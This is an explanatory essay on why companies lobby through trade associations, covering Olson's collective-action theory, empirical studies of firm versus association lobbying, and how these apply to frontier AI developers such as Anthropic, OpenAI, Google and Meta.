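# Why Corporations Route Political Positions Through Trade Associations

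## What trade associations are and how companies lobby through them

A trade association represents an industry to government and the public. Its member companies fund it, mainly through dues. Hospitals, drug makers, estate agents and software firms all have trade associations, and a large company often belongs to several. Lobbying by an association on its members' behalf is called association lobbying. A large company usually also does direct lobbying, which means lobbying in its own name through its own staff or hired firms. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, says it advocates through both its public policy team and trade associations, and it publishes a list of the associations it has joined.

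Associations are among the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a compilation of the reports lobbyists must file with Congress, puts federal lobbying spending at $5.33 billion in 2025, on behalf of about 20,000 clients. The five largest clients over all the years on file are membership associations, and no single company ranks near the top. The US Chamber of Commerce leads with $1.4 billion, followed by the National Association of Realtors with $954 million and then the associations of drug makers, doctors and hospitals.

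Companies that already employ lobbyists also pay trade associations to lobby for them. The extra staff would explain part of this, but it doesn't explain as well why an association sometimes takes a position that its member does not state. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework for AI policy and a bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules while they test products. The committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes Meta and Microsoft, as well as five associations: TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), NetChoice, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the US Chamber. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although all three have joined TechNet.

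The three companies may be absent from the list because they disliked the bill, had no view of it, or were content to let TechNet speak for them. Google has no general rule against signing beside an association, since it appears with Meta and ITI on another *List of Supporting Organizations* from the Senate Commerce Committee. Google decides case by case, and outsiders rarely learn why. The reasons matter more than usual for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because several have made public safety commitments that outsiders can compare with what their associations ask for.

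### Trade associations and similar bodies

A cross-industry chamber takes members from every trade. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for example, runs a Technology Engagement Center that works for businesses in every industry that use technology, as well as those that sell it. Such broad membership creates conflicts. A bank that buys an AI model and the company that built it may want different rules on who pays when the model makes a mistake.

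Companies and associations also form temporary coalitions around a single bill or dispute. These tend to have little or no permanent staff and dissolve when the fight ends. Technical standards bodies last longer, but their job is to write specifications for engineers to build to. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, maintains many of the internet's basic protocols. Companies compete for advantage there too, but over specifications rather than laws.

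Trade associations differ from front groups in disclosing whom they represent. A front group presents itself as independent while a company or industry funds and directs it. TechNet openly represents technology companies, so a legislator who reads its letter knows roughly whose interests are behind it, even without knowing which member cared most. A front group would lose most of its use to its sponsor if the legislator knew who paid for it.

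American trade associations and chambers of commerce are generally tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers non-profit business leagues whose earnings do not go to private individuals. They may lobby without a fixed limit, but members cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying.

### From a staff draft to a signed letter

Trade associations usually scale dues to a member's size, and few publish what their largest members pay. Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council*, a directory entry, lists ITI's fees as $3,000 to $6,000 for general members and $12,000 to $25,000 for contributors, and its 2021 revenue as $20.5 million. ITI would need more than 800 members paying $25,000 each to raise that much, but it has usually described itself as having about 80. Either the biggest companies pay far more than the listed rates, or a good part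 of the income comes from other fees.

A trade association's board, which commonly includes executives of large member companies, sets priorities and hires the president. Policy committees, made up mostly of the member companies' own lobbyists and lawyers, handle subjects such as privacy, trade or AI. Permanent staff do the daily work. TechNet, a technology trade association, tells prospective members that its teams lobby in Washington and in all 50 states, follow legislation, and report on where a bill stands and who has a stake in it.

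Associations seldom publish how they settle on a position, and their rules differ, but they usually follow a similar process. If a state legislator introduces a bill requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, a staff member at the association notices it, summarizes it and drafts a letter, very often by adapting one from a similar fight in another state. Staff email the draft to the AI committee with a deadline for comments, which may be only a day or two away if a hearing is close. Companies with strong views send edits. Companies that have no strong views, or no lawyer free that week, send nothing, and staff commonly take their silence as consent.

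The staff then merge the edits. When two members want opposite things, the staff look for wording both can accept, or they drop the point. A serious split may go to the board, or it may keep the association from taking a position. If the letter goes ahead, the president or a staff lobbyist signs it, and the association sends it to the legislator on its letterhead. Member companies' lobbyists may meet the same legislator that week on behalf of their own companies and cite the letter as the industry's view.

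Only the last step is normally visible. In March 2026, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) announced that it had joined TechNet, SIIA and the software association BSA in a letter to the White House about the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The four associations praised the administration for promoting American leadership in AI, but warned that designating "any one American company" a supply-chain risk would have unintended consequences that could undermine that goal. CCIA, ITI, SIIA and TechNet also signed a friend-of-the-court brief in the lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War.

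Associations signed the letter, so an outsider cannot tell from the signatures who asked for it, whether any member objected, or whether Anthropic's competitors supported it warmly or merely let it pass. Acting through an association can hide a company's role in a brave request as well as an unpopular one, so the motive need not be discreditable. A company that sells to the federal government might sincerely want to defend a rival from the White House but prefer not to do so alone.

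### The associations that lobby on AI

TechNet calls itself a network of chief executives and senior executives from the "innovation economy". Its strength is in the states. *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a file by the campaign group Tech Oversight on the industry's resistance to a child-safety bill, reproduces a 2021 passage from TechNet's website that lists offices in Albany, Austin, Boston, Chicago, Olympia, Sacramento and Tallahassee, among other places. State legislatures have passed some of the most important American laws on frontier AI, so an office in Sacramento or Albany is useful for lobbying.

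CCIA is older and more international. It says it has championed open markets, systems and networks for more than 50 years, and it lobbies the European Union as well as American federal and state governments. ITI dates back to 1916. According to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), it works on digital trade, supply chains, sustainability standards and data privacy for members that include Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel.

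NetChoice, whose members have included Google and Meta, is best known for suing states over laws on internet platforms. BSA represents makers of business software, and SIIA represents software companies as well as publishers and sellers of information. The US Chamber of Commerce also has members from other industries.

Chamber of Progress is harder to classify. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, founded it as a centre-left voice for the technology industry. It has partner companies instead of ordinary members, and Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* identifies OpenAI and Apple as partners. The group says its partners have no seats on its board and no vote or veto over its positions. If that is true in practice, a partner has less formal power over what the group says than a TechNet member has over a TechNet letter, though it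 can still stop paying.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. OpenAI said at the launch that the Forum would not lobby governments. Safety staff from these companies use it to compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities and to publish technical reports on safety practice. Under a 2025 agreement, the companies also share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

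The Forum's founders did, however, name work with policymakers among its aims, and a shared industry account of good safety practice can end up in a rule without anyone lobbying a legislator. Under federal law, for instance, a written comment in a public proceeding does not count as a lobbying contact. The Forum is probably best understood as a technical body with some influence on policy. Its reports do not bind TechNet or CCIA, so a developer can endorse a safety practice through the Forum while another association it pays opposes a law requiring that practice.

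Membership changes, and associations do not always date their announcements, so the table below gives the kind and date of the evidence for each of four frontier developers. A dash means it is unknown whether the company is a member.

| Body | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Joining notice, undated | Executive on its council, 2026 | Listed as a member, January 2022 | Joining notice, undated |
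| CCIA | – | Employee on its board, undated | – | – |
| ITI | Former member | Named as a member, January 2026 | – | – |
| Chamber of Progress | – | – | – | Partner company, undated |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founder, 2023 | Founder, 2023 | Joined 2024 | Founder, 2023 |

The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from TechNet's *Member Announcements*, whose order indicates that OpenAI joined first. The entry for Meta comes from Tech Oversight's file and is old, so it may be out of date. Google sits on the TechNet council and appears in CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives*, which is good evidence that it belongs to both associations, since companies do not normally help run an association they have not joined. Anthropic has left ITI. The table does not include NetChoice, BSA, SIIA or the US Chamber, but any of the four developers may belong to them.

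### What the developers spend in their own name

Direct lobbying by the newer developers has grown very fast. Anthropic reported spending $250,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to LegiList. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both company records (Quartz, 2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, puts spending for the half-year at $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, when it spent a little over $3.1 million.

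Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. According to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

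A company's "direct" lobbying total is meant to include what it paid to outside lobbying firms, and it can also include the part of its association dues that went on lobbying. It leaves out lobbying in the states, where TechNet is most active. The total also doesn't show whether a company lobbied for or against a measure such as a safety standard. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation, but POGO noted that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

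The figures show that the larger developers have their own lobbyists. A company that spends $5.9 million on lobbying in three months does not need TechNet to get a meeting in Washington. Researchers in political science and management have offered several other reasons for joining, and more than one can apply to the same company.

Companies may lobby through trade associations to share the cost. A favourable law benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to get it, so firms have reason to split the bill and make sure that others pay their part. Companies may also want to avoid blame, since customers, employees and voters find it harder to tie a position to a company when an association has signed the letter. Both explanations assume that the association takes roughly the position the company wants, which may not be the case. Members with different views may settle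 on a weak position in committee, or those least ready for a new rule may stop the association from supporting it. The largest members may also control the association, in which case its letters are a fair guide to what those companies want but not to what other members want.

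## Sharing the cost: Olson's theory of collective action

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known account of why firms find it hard to share the cost of lobbying. He argued that people with a common interest often would not organize to pursue it, even if they were all rational and agreed on how to achieve it. Many political scientists of the time had assumed that they would.

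Olson starts from the premise that a favourable law is a collective good, a benefit that reaches every firm in a group whether or not it paid. A tariff on imported steel raises the price for every domestic steelmaker, including one that has never hired a lobbyist. He also assumes that each firm compares its own gain with its own cost. If a steelmaker with a tenth of the market spends another dollar on lobbying, it pays the whole dollar but receives only about a tenth of what that dollar brings the industry. It therefore stops spending long before the industry would want it to. It would also prefer that other steelmakers paid, since it gets the tariff either way. Enjoying a collective good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding.

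A firm might still pay if it feared that its own refusal would lead others to refuse too. Olson accepted this for small groups, where one missing payment noticeably raises what the others must pay. In a large group nobody notices one missing payment, so the firm has no reason to fear that others will refuse in response.

### A worked example

Suppose an industry has four firms, and spending T million dollars on lobbying brings them a combined 20√T million dollars. Each additional dollar of lobbying brings in less than the one before, so $1 million brings in $20 million, but $16 million brings in only $80 million. A firm that receives a share s of the gain and pays for all the lobbying itself is left with 20s√T − T million dollars. Each extra dollar it spends brings it 10s/√T dollars, so it keeps spending until that figure falls to one, at T = 100s².

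The largest firm gets 40% of the gain and the other three get 20% each. The largest firm spends $16 million (100 × 0.4² = 16). A smaller firm on its own would spend $4 million, but once $16 million has been spent, another dollar would bring it only 50 cents, so it pays nothing.

The largest firm receives $32 million and pays $16 million, which leaves it with $16 million. Each smaller firm receives $16 million and pays nothing, so the largest firm ends up no better off than the others, despite having twice as much at stake. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that the costs were out of proportion to the benefits.

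The industry would do best by spending $100 million, the amount a single firm would choose if it received all of the gain. No firm has a reason to spend that much alone, but all four would be better off if they agreed to split the cost in proportion to their gains.

| | Share of gain | Pays, each acting alone | Net gain | Pays, splitting $100 million | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm | 40% | $16m | $16m | $40m | $40m |
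| Each smaller firm | 20% | 0 | $16m | $20m | $20m |
| Whole industry | 100% | $16m | $64m | $100m | $100m |

Olson argued that voluntary payments reach the best level for the group only if members share the cost in proportion to their benefits. Under any other split, at least one firm pays more of the next dollar than it gets back in benefit, so it will want to stop paying before the group reaches that level. Trade associations that scale dues to a member's size come close to a proportional split, at least if bigger members also gain more from the laws the association wants.

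But the agreement is fragile. A smaller firm that stops paying its $20 million reduces the group's spending to $80 million, still receives about $36 million, and is $16 million better off. If all three smaller firms do this, the largest goes back to spending $16 million alone. It could threaten to spend even less unless they pay, but it would lose money by carrying out the threat, so they have little reason to believe it. Olson added that real cases are usually milder. A firm that has already paid a great deal becomes more careful with what it has left, and firms that have paid nothing have more to spare, so the largest member seldom pays the entire cost.

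### Why business organizes more easily than consumers

Whether a group gets its law depends on how much each member has at stake and whether members can see what the others are doing. Olson used these two factors to distinguish three types of group. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, as the largest firm does in the example. In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is paying. Such a group may get its law, but only if its members coordinate. A latent group has so many members that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so it will do nothing unless someone compels its members to pay or gives them a separate reason to.

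The cost of getting started makes this worse for groups with many small members. Suppose the firms in the example must first spend $1 million on an office and staff. Not counting that expense, a firm with a share s of the gain nets 100s² million dollars by lobbying alone at its preferred level. That is $16 million for a firm with 40% of the gain but only $250,000 for a firm with 5%. No firm with less than 10% would start alone. Twenty firms with 5% each would need an agreement first, and reaching one also costs more as the number of parties grows.

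Consumers are the standard example of a latent group. A tariff that costs each of 50 million households $5 a year takes $250 million in total, but no household will spend more than $5 fighting it. The producers who gain from the tariff may number a dozen, each with millions at stake. Olson cites figures from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider showing that 153 of the 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members bore nearly 50% of the cost. These figures are more than 60 years old, but they match the unequal burden that the theory predicts.

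The advantage belongs to particular industries. Business as a whole is a latent group, so Olson thought the US Chamber of Commerce had no more than its share of power. The Chamber has since become the biggest spender on federal lobbying, which seems to count against his view. But his account of its fundraising may explain this. The Chamber sold special memberships to very large companies, which gain or lose so much from national policy that they will pay even when most businesses don't.

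### Lobbying as a by-product of services

Some latent groups do organize. Olson explained this with selective incentives, which are benefits that only paying members receive, or penalties that fall only on those who don't pay. The American Medical Association, for example, helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published medical journals. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received its main journal, while fewer than 30% read any medical literature besides that journal and the state societies' journals. These services gave doctors good reason to join even if they cared nothing for the association's politics. The association could then spend part of their dues on lobbying, which made lobbying a by-product of the services.

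Trade associations offer services too. In Olson's day these included trade statistics, credit references on customers, help collecting bills, and technical research. TechNet's reports to members on where state bills stand would also count, if outsiders can't get them.

Olson partly acknowledged a difficulty with the by-product theory. The services have to be worth enough to members to cover both the cost of providing them and the share of dues that goes to lobbying. In a perfectly competitive market, an association couldn't charge that much, because another supplier could sell the same statistics without charging for the lobbying. An association therefore needs to offer something that others can't easily copy. One possibility is a seat on a policy committee alongside competitors' lobbyists, which a company can't get from a newsletter.

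A member that values an association's services has a reason to stay even when it disagrees with the association's policy. Olson thought this might explain why many lobbying organizations take positions that their members must dislike. A developer could belong to TechNet for the bill tracking and put up with some of the letters. Membership alone is therefore weak evidence that a company agrees with a particular letter.

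But this defence works better for small members than for large ones. Olson offered the by-product theory for latent groups, where one member's departure changes nothing. The departure of one of the largest technology companies would matter to an association with a few dozen members. Its dues are probably a noticeable part of the association's budget, and staff will notice if it objects to a draft.

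### Joining for political reasons

In *The Organization of Interests* (1980), the political scientist Terry Moe replied that members also join for political reasons. Olson had assumed that members know how little difference their own dues make, but Moe argued that members with imperfect information may overestimate their effect and so find it worthwhile to pay for lobbying. They may also support an association because they believe in its aims. In the worked example, a smaller firm gets back 50 cents for each extra dollar it contributes. If it believes that lobbying is three times as effective as it is, it expects $1.50 and contributes.

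Some evidence suggests that members value the lobbying. The World Bank's *Business associations good for businesses bad for taxpayers and consumers* reports a 2005 survey of close to 10,000 firms in 27 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. More than 40% belonged to a business association, and close to 52% of members said they benefited from its lobbying. But a firm can benefit from lobbying without having joined for it, and a free-rider might have given the same answer. Moe's reply is also more persuasive for a small manufacturer than for Google, whose own lobbyists should have a fair idea of what another contribution to an association will achieve.

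Associations can also get around free-riding by raising money from outside their membership. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, surveyed 913 national groups of all kinds and received 564 usable replies. The groups depended even more on outside funds than on attracting members. Trade associations get most of their money from dues, so this probably applies less to them than to groups such as Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners pay without being members.

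### Testing the theory on firms

If free-riding holds lobbying back, firms in concentrated industries, where a few companies make most of the sales, should lobby more than firms in industries with many small competitors. Hansen, Mitchell and Drope tested this in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), using 1,167 companies from the Fortune 1000 and the largest foreign investors in the United States. They recorded whether each company lobbied, gave to candidates through a political action committee, or gave "soft money" to political parties during the 1999–2000 election cycle. About two-thirds did at least one of these.

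Industries are hard to define, and a poor definition could hide a real effect, so Hansen and colleagues tried eight measures of market structure. These included the share of sales held by the four largest firms, the number of firms in the industry, and the company's own share of industry revenue. None had a statistically significant effect on any of the three activities in the direction Olson's theory predicts. A few had significant effects in the opposite direction.

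Government contracts and federal court cases did predict lobbying. Hansen and colleagues concluded that companies often lobby for private goods, such as a contract or relief from a regulator's action, which go to one firm and leave nothing for others to free-ride on. Companies that lobbied spent an average of about $1 million on it, while those that gave soft money averaged about $230,000 and those that gave through political action committees averaged about $150,000. This fits the conclusion, because lobbying is the easiest of the three to aim at a specific benefit.

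The result is weaker evidence against Olson's theory than it first appears, because nearly every company in the sample was large, and he expected large firms to pay. Companies with higher revenue were also more likely to be politically active in almost all of the tests, as one would expect if large firms bear the cost for small ones. But large companies also have more of every kind of business with government, so their political activity doesn't show that they are paying for collective goods.

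Most earlier tests had also used American data. Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle (2014), in *Lobbying and the collective action problem*, therefore used World Bank surveys of between 29,000 and 48,000 firms in 52 to 74 countries, depending on the question. The surveys asked managers whether their firm had lobbied the government in the last two years and whether it belonged to a business association or chamber of commerce. Barber and colleagues calculated how concentrated sales were in each industry in each country, then ran the test with many combinations of other variables so that the result would not depend on which ones they chose. Concentration did not predict whether firms lobbied or whether they belonged to an association or chamber.

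Their measure of concentration treats the surveyed firms as if they were the whole industry, which makes every industry look more concentrated than it is and could make a modest effect harder to detect. The survey also didn't ask why firms joined associations or what they lobbied for. It does show that association membership is much more common than lobbying. In Spain, 73% of firms belonged to an association and 6% had lobbied, and membership exceeded lobbying in every country where managers answered both questions. This could be because firms that can't justify lobbying alone are sharing the cost, but they may simply want the services. Some countries also legally require firms to join a chamber, including Germany, where 84% of firms reported belonging to an association.

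Evidence on the associations themselves supports the theory better. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* (Drope and Hansen, 2009) used lobbying data on American trade associations from 1999–2000 and found that concentrated industries were more likely to have politically active ones. The two American results can both be true, because having a few big firms may help an industry set up and fund an active association without making any one company more likely to lobby on its own. The question isn't settled, since other research finds that firms in competitive industries do more of their lobbying together.

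### What cost-sharing leaves unexplained

Hansen and colleagues noticed that their answer raised a new question. If companies mostly want private goods, they have little reason to join associations, but more than 70% of the politically active companies in the sample belonged to politically active associations, compared with 13% of the inactive companies. Hansen and colleagues suggested that association lobbying may be more about collective goods, or that members use associations to get private benefits, including information about what the government and their rivals are planning.

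In Olson's model, a large firm gains from an association if the association persuades smaller firms to pay, which is a good reason for Google or Meta to join one. The model also implies that either company would lobby for the same law in its own name if the association closed, since the largest firm in the example spends its $16 million whether or not anyone helps. Olson noted that a privileged group needs no organization to get what it wants. The model gives a firm no reason to keep quiet while its association speaks.

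Some of the things companies leave to associations would cost almost nothing to do themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have joined TechNet on Senator Cruz's list of supporters by sending an email. If any of them wanted his framework to pass, it can't have stayed off the list to save money, and avoiding blame is a more likely reason.

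## When companies lobby alone and when they lobby together

A company that wants something from government can ask for it alone, through an association, or both. An association splits the cost among its members, and a request from a whole industry looks less self-serving than a request from one company. But the company gives up some control, because the association's staff have to keep all the members reasonably happy and will usually drop a demand that helps one member at another's expense.

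The value of a broad request seems to depend on how competitive politics is. Marques, Govorun and Pyle (2014), in *The Political Roots of Intermediated Lobbying*, used a 2010 survey of businesses across Russia, where some regions still had fairly competitive politics and a narrow elite controlled others. Businesses in the more competitive regions were no more likely to lobby, but those that did were more likely to go through an association. This could be because officials who might lose an election don't want voters to think that one company controls them, or because associations are cheaper to run where politics is freer. Marques and colleagues favour the first explanation, because in a second survey the managers of narrow associations said officials were more receptive to them in the less competitive regions.

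American industries all lobby the same Congress, however, and some use associations far more than others. Differences in political competition can't explain that.

### A model of lobbying for tariffs

*Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011) looks to how companies compete to explain why they lobby alone or together. In its model, two domestic firms make different products, and each competes with a foreign rival that makes an identical product. A tariff raises the foreign rival's costs, so the domestic firm can raise its price by the amount of the tariff before customers switch to the import. Each firm can lobby for a tariff on its own product, or the two can form an association and lobby for the same tariff on both.

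The government cares about public welfare but also values what lobbyists provide, such as information and draft legislation. It will grant a tariff if it gets enough lobbying to make up for the harm to the public. The firms first decide whether to form an association. They then make offers to the government, which accepts or rejects them, and finally they produce and sell.

Whether two domestic firms lobby alone or together depends on how readily customers switch between their products. If one firm lobbies alone and wins a tariff, it can charge more, but some of its customers will leave for the other firm's product, whose price hasn't risen. The more similar the products, the more customers leave, and the less the tariff is worth to the firm. If the firms lobby together, both prices rise and customers gain nothing by switching. But each firm is then tempted to free-ride, so it contributes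 less than would be best for both.

Let g stand for how substitutable the products are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Let m be the gap between what the product costs to make and the price at which customers would stop buying it, and let k be the dollars of lobbying that the government wants for each dollar of harm. The model then gives these tariffs:

- Each firm lobbying alone: m(1 − g) / (2 + k − g(1 + k))
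- Both lobbying through an association: m / (2(1 + k))

If m is $12 and k is 1, the association gets a tariff of $3 at any value of g, while the tariff each firm gets alone falls as the products become more similar.

| Substitutability (g) | Tariff alone | Tariff through an association | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $3.00 | Alone |
| 0.25 | $3.60 | $3.00 | Alone |
| 0.5 | $3.00 | $3.00 | Either |
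| 0.6 | $2.67 | $3.00 | Together |

The two firms would do best with a $4 tariff on both products. If the products are unrelated, each firm gets that tariff by lobbying alone, and an association would only add free-riding. Once g exceeds k/(1 + k), which is one half here, losing customers by acting alone costs a firm more than free-riding does, so it prefers the association.

An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Competition and Political Organization* (2009), allows for any number of firms. More firms give customers more alternatives, which makes a tariff on a single product less valuable, but they also make free-riding inside the association worse. Adding firms can therefore make joint lobbying more or less likely, whereas closer substitutes always make it more likely.

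The model works less well when the domestic products are nearly identical. It assumes that cheap imports keep domestic prices down, but competition between the two domestic firms would then keep prices down anyway, and a tariff would do little for either of them.

### What American companies did

To test the model, Bombardini and Trebbi used federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001, which name the issues lobbied on. This let them pick out spending on trade and match it to industries. They then calculated how much of each industry's trade lobbying came from individual companies and how much from associations.

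Companies did an average of 67% of the lobbying in an industry, but in most industries either companies or associations did nearly all of it. In 40% to 55% of industries, depending on the sample, companies did more than 90% of the lobbying themselves. In another 15% to 20%, associations did more than 90%.

Industries with more substitutable products relied more on associations, as the model predicts. Bombardini and Trebbi divided industries into thirds by substitutability. Compared with the least substitutable third, the companies' share was 27.5 percentage points lower in the middle third and 18.2 points lower in the top third. These figures measure an underlying tendency, which the statistical method allows to fall below 0% or rise above 100% because so many industries have a share at one of those limits. The differences in the observed share were much smaller, at 5.7 and 3.6 points. The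 model also implies that the share declines steadily as substitutability rises, but it was lower in the middle third than in the top third.

Companies also did more of their own lobbying in industries where the four largest firms made a larger share of the sales. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the companies' underlying share of lobbying was about 7 points higher. This estimate fell to 3 or 4 points once Bombardini and Trebbi accounted for substitutability and other measures of competition.

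These results fit poorly with a simple free-riding account, in which competitive industries with many small firms should find it hardest to share the cost of an association. But the results concern how an industry divides its lobbying between individual firms and associations, and free-riding may still reduce the total. In the 2009 version, industries with more substitutable products also spent less on trade lobbying overall. Yet the industries that relied on associations had higher trade protection, and Bombardini and Trebbi did not settle why.

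The results are compatible with Drope and Hansen's finding that concentrated industries are more likely to have politically active associations, since a few large companies can fund an association and still spend far more on their own lobbyists.

### Confidential information at the FCC

Companies may also lobby alone to protect their secrets. Lobbying can involve explaining a pricing plan or an unreleased product, and the other members of an association are often competitors. In *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Tiller (2000) tested this explanation using lobbying of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications. Companies and associations must report each private approach they make to FCC officials about a pending decision. De Figueiredo and Tiller collected the reports filed in January and February 1998, which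 gave them 823 contacts on 101 issues after they excluded government bodies and incomplete records.

A regulator and a telecommunications lawyer rated each issue from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how closely companies' interests agreed, how easily a company could free-ride, and how much confidential information it would have to give an association. A second regulator checked some of the ratings. De Figueiredo and Tiller then compared the ratings with who had lobbied.

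Among large firms, defined as members of the Fortune 1000, each extra point on the rating for confidential information made it 24 percentage points more likely that no association lobbied on the issue. The effect reversed when a company would have to reveal its secrets to the FCC even if it lobbied alone. Each extra point on the rating for this disclosure made it 25 percentage points more likely that at least one association lobbied, presumably because the company had less left to protect.

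Large firms made fewer lobbying contacts when free-riding was easier, as Olson would expect, but associations were more likely to take part. A 1% rise in the free-riding rating went with 2.2% fewer contacts, while each extra point went with a 31-percentage-point higher chance that at least one association took part. So large firms lobby less for benefits that everyone will enjoy, but tend to lobby together when they do seek them. This fits Bombardini and Trebbi's results on trade.

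De Figueiredo and Tiller expected companies to lobby alone when they could win something for themselves, but that prospect had no clear effect on whether large firms lobbied alone or together. Small firms showed no sensible pattern, perhaps because many of them can't afford a lobbyist and so have no real choice.

The exact numbers are also uncertain. The two ratings for confidential information, one for what an association would learn and one for what the FCC would learn, had a correlation of 0.81, so their effects are hard to separate with only 101 issues. The direction of the results is more reliable, since it held across nearly all the statistical methods de Figueiredo and Tiller tried.

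### Divided industries and the long-run trend

An association is also less useful when its members want different things, because it can't easily speak for all of them. *Economic globalization and the fracturing of business interest representation in the European Union* (Hanegraaff, Poletti and Aizenberg, 2023) argues that globalization has made such disagreements more common. A manufacturer with factories in Asia and a competitor that produces only in Europe may once have wanted the same tariff, but now the first wants cheap imports and the second wants protection from them.

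Hanegraaff and colleagues analyzed almost 14,000 contacts between business and senior European Commission staff, mostly from 2014 to 2019. Their model predicted that individual companies would account for 42% of contacts in the sectors with the fewest companies operating outside the EU and 65% in the sectors with the most, with associations accounting for the rest. Companies with headquarters outside the EU were also more likely to lobby alone.

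Multinational companies tend to be large, so they may lobby alone because they can afford to. Hanegraaff and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by accounting for how concentrated each sector was. They also looked at companies with operations in several EU countries, which tend to be large too but face much the same rules as their domestic competitors. Sectors with more of these companies did not have significantly more direct lobbying. This makes disagreement a more plausible explanation than size, though the researchers did not measure disagreement itself, and they compared sectors rather than following them over time.

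Earlier work that they cite estimated that companies' share of EU lobbying rose from 26% in 2008 to 41% in 2018, while business associations' share fell from 49% to 33%.

The United States did not see the same shift. *The Evolution of Firm Lobbying in American Politics* (2026), a research note in the *British Journal of Political Science*, tested whether companies had displaced associations, using about 180,000 records of federal lobbying from 1999 to 2018. Companies accounted for around 45% of lobbying throughout the period and business associations for around 20%, with unions, citizen groups and others making up the rest. The data included almost five times as many companies as associations, so the average association was roughly twice as active as the average company.

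American companies may have turned to their own lobbyists earlier, which could explain the difference. The sociologist Mark Mizruchi has argued that American business began to split up politically in the 1970s, well before these records start. The figures count lobbying records rather than dollars, so they would miss a shift in spending. They also end in 2018, before OpenAI and Anthropic had much presence in Washington.

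### What this predicts for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies have most of the features associated with lobbying alone. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their models and businesses differ, so a rule that suits one may hurt another. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, Google also has a large cloud business, and Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on selling access to their models. These companies also wouldn't want to discuss secrets about training methods and unreleased models in a committee of competitors.

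The research therefore suggests that developers will do much of their own lobbying, especially on government contracts, export licences and rules that affect them unequally. They would probably use associations mainly for measures that help all of them and that no developer could get for itself alone. One example is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress is unlikely to override California's AI law for OpenAI alone, so a company that pays for its own lobbying for preemption is also helping its competitors.

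The spending figures fit the first prediction. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That and the $5.9 million it spent in the third quarter add up to nearly two-thirds of ITI's revenue for 2021. OpenAI and Anthropic have also caught up with much older companies. In the second quarter, they spent close to what Nvidia ($1.25 million) and Oracle ($2 million) did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

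The developers' choice of associations fits too. The Frontier Model Forum, which most closely matches their industry, was not set up to lobby. The associations that do lobby for them, such as TechNet, also represent many companies that don't train frontier models.

But this is only a rough test. A proper one would repeat Bombardini and Trebbi's calculation for AI and compare what companies and associations each spend on it, which can't be done with the published totals. Fortune, citing the political reform group Issue One, reported that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. But Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) describes a review of the 11 companies "along with their associated trade associations", so the total may include both. Companies' own totals can also include association dues, and they leave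 out state lobbying.

The second prediction fits the evidence less well. Developers also lobby in their own names on matters that affect the whole industry. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, and according to Gold, AI companies were raising antitrust law in the third quarter. Associations sometimes take up the problems of a single company, as four of them did when they wrote to the White House about Anthropic.

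Disagreement among companies explains the lobbying on safety standards better than product differences do. A safety standard applies to every developer, but some could meet it much more easily than others. A company that wants a strict standard may have to lobby for it alone because its association won't.

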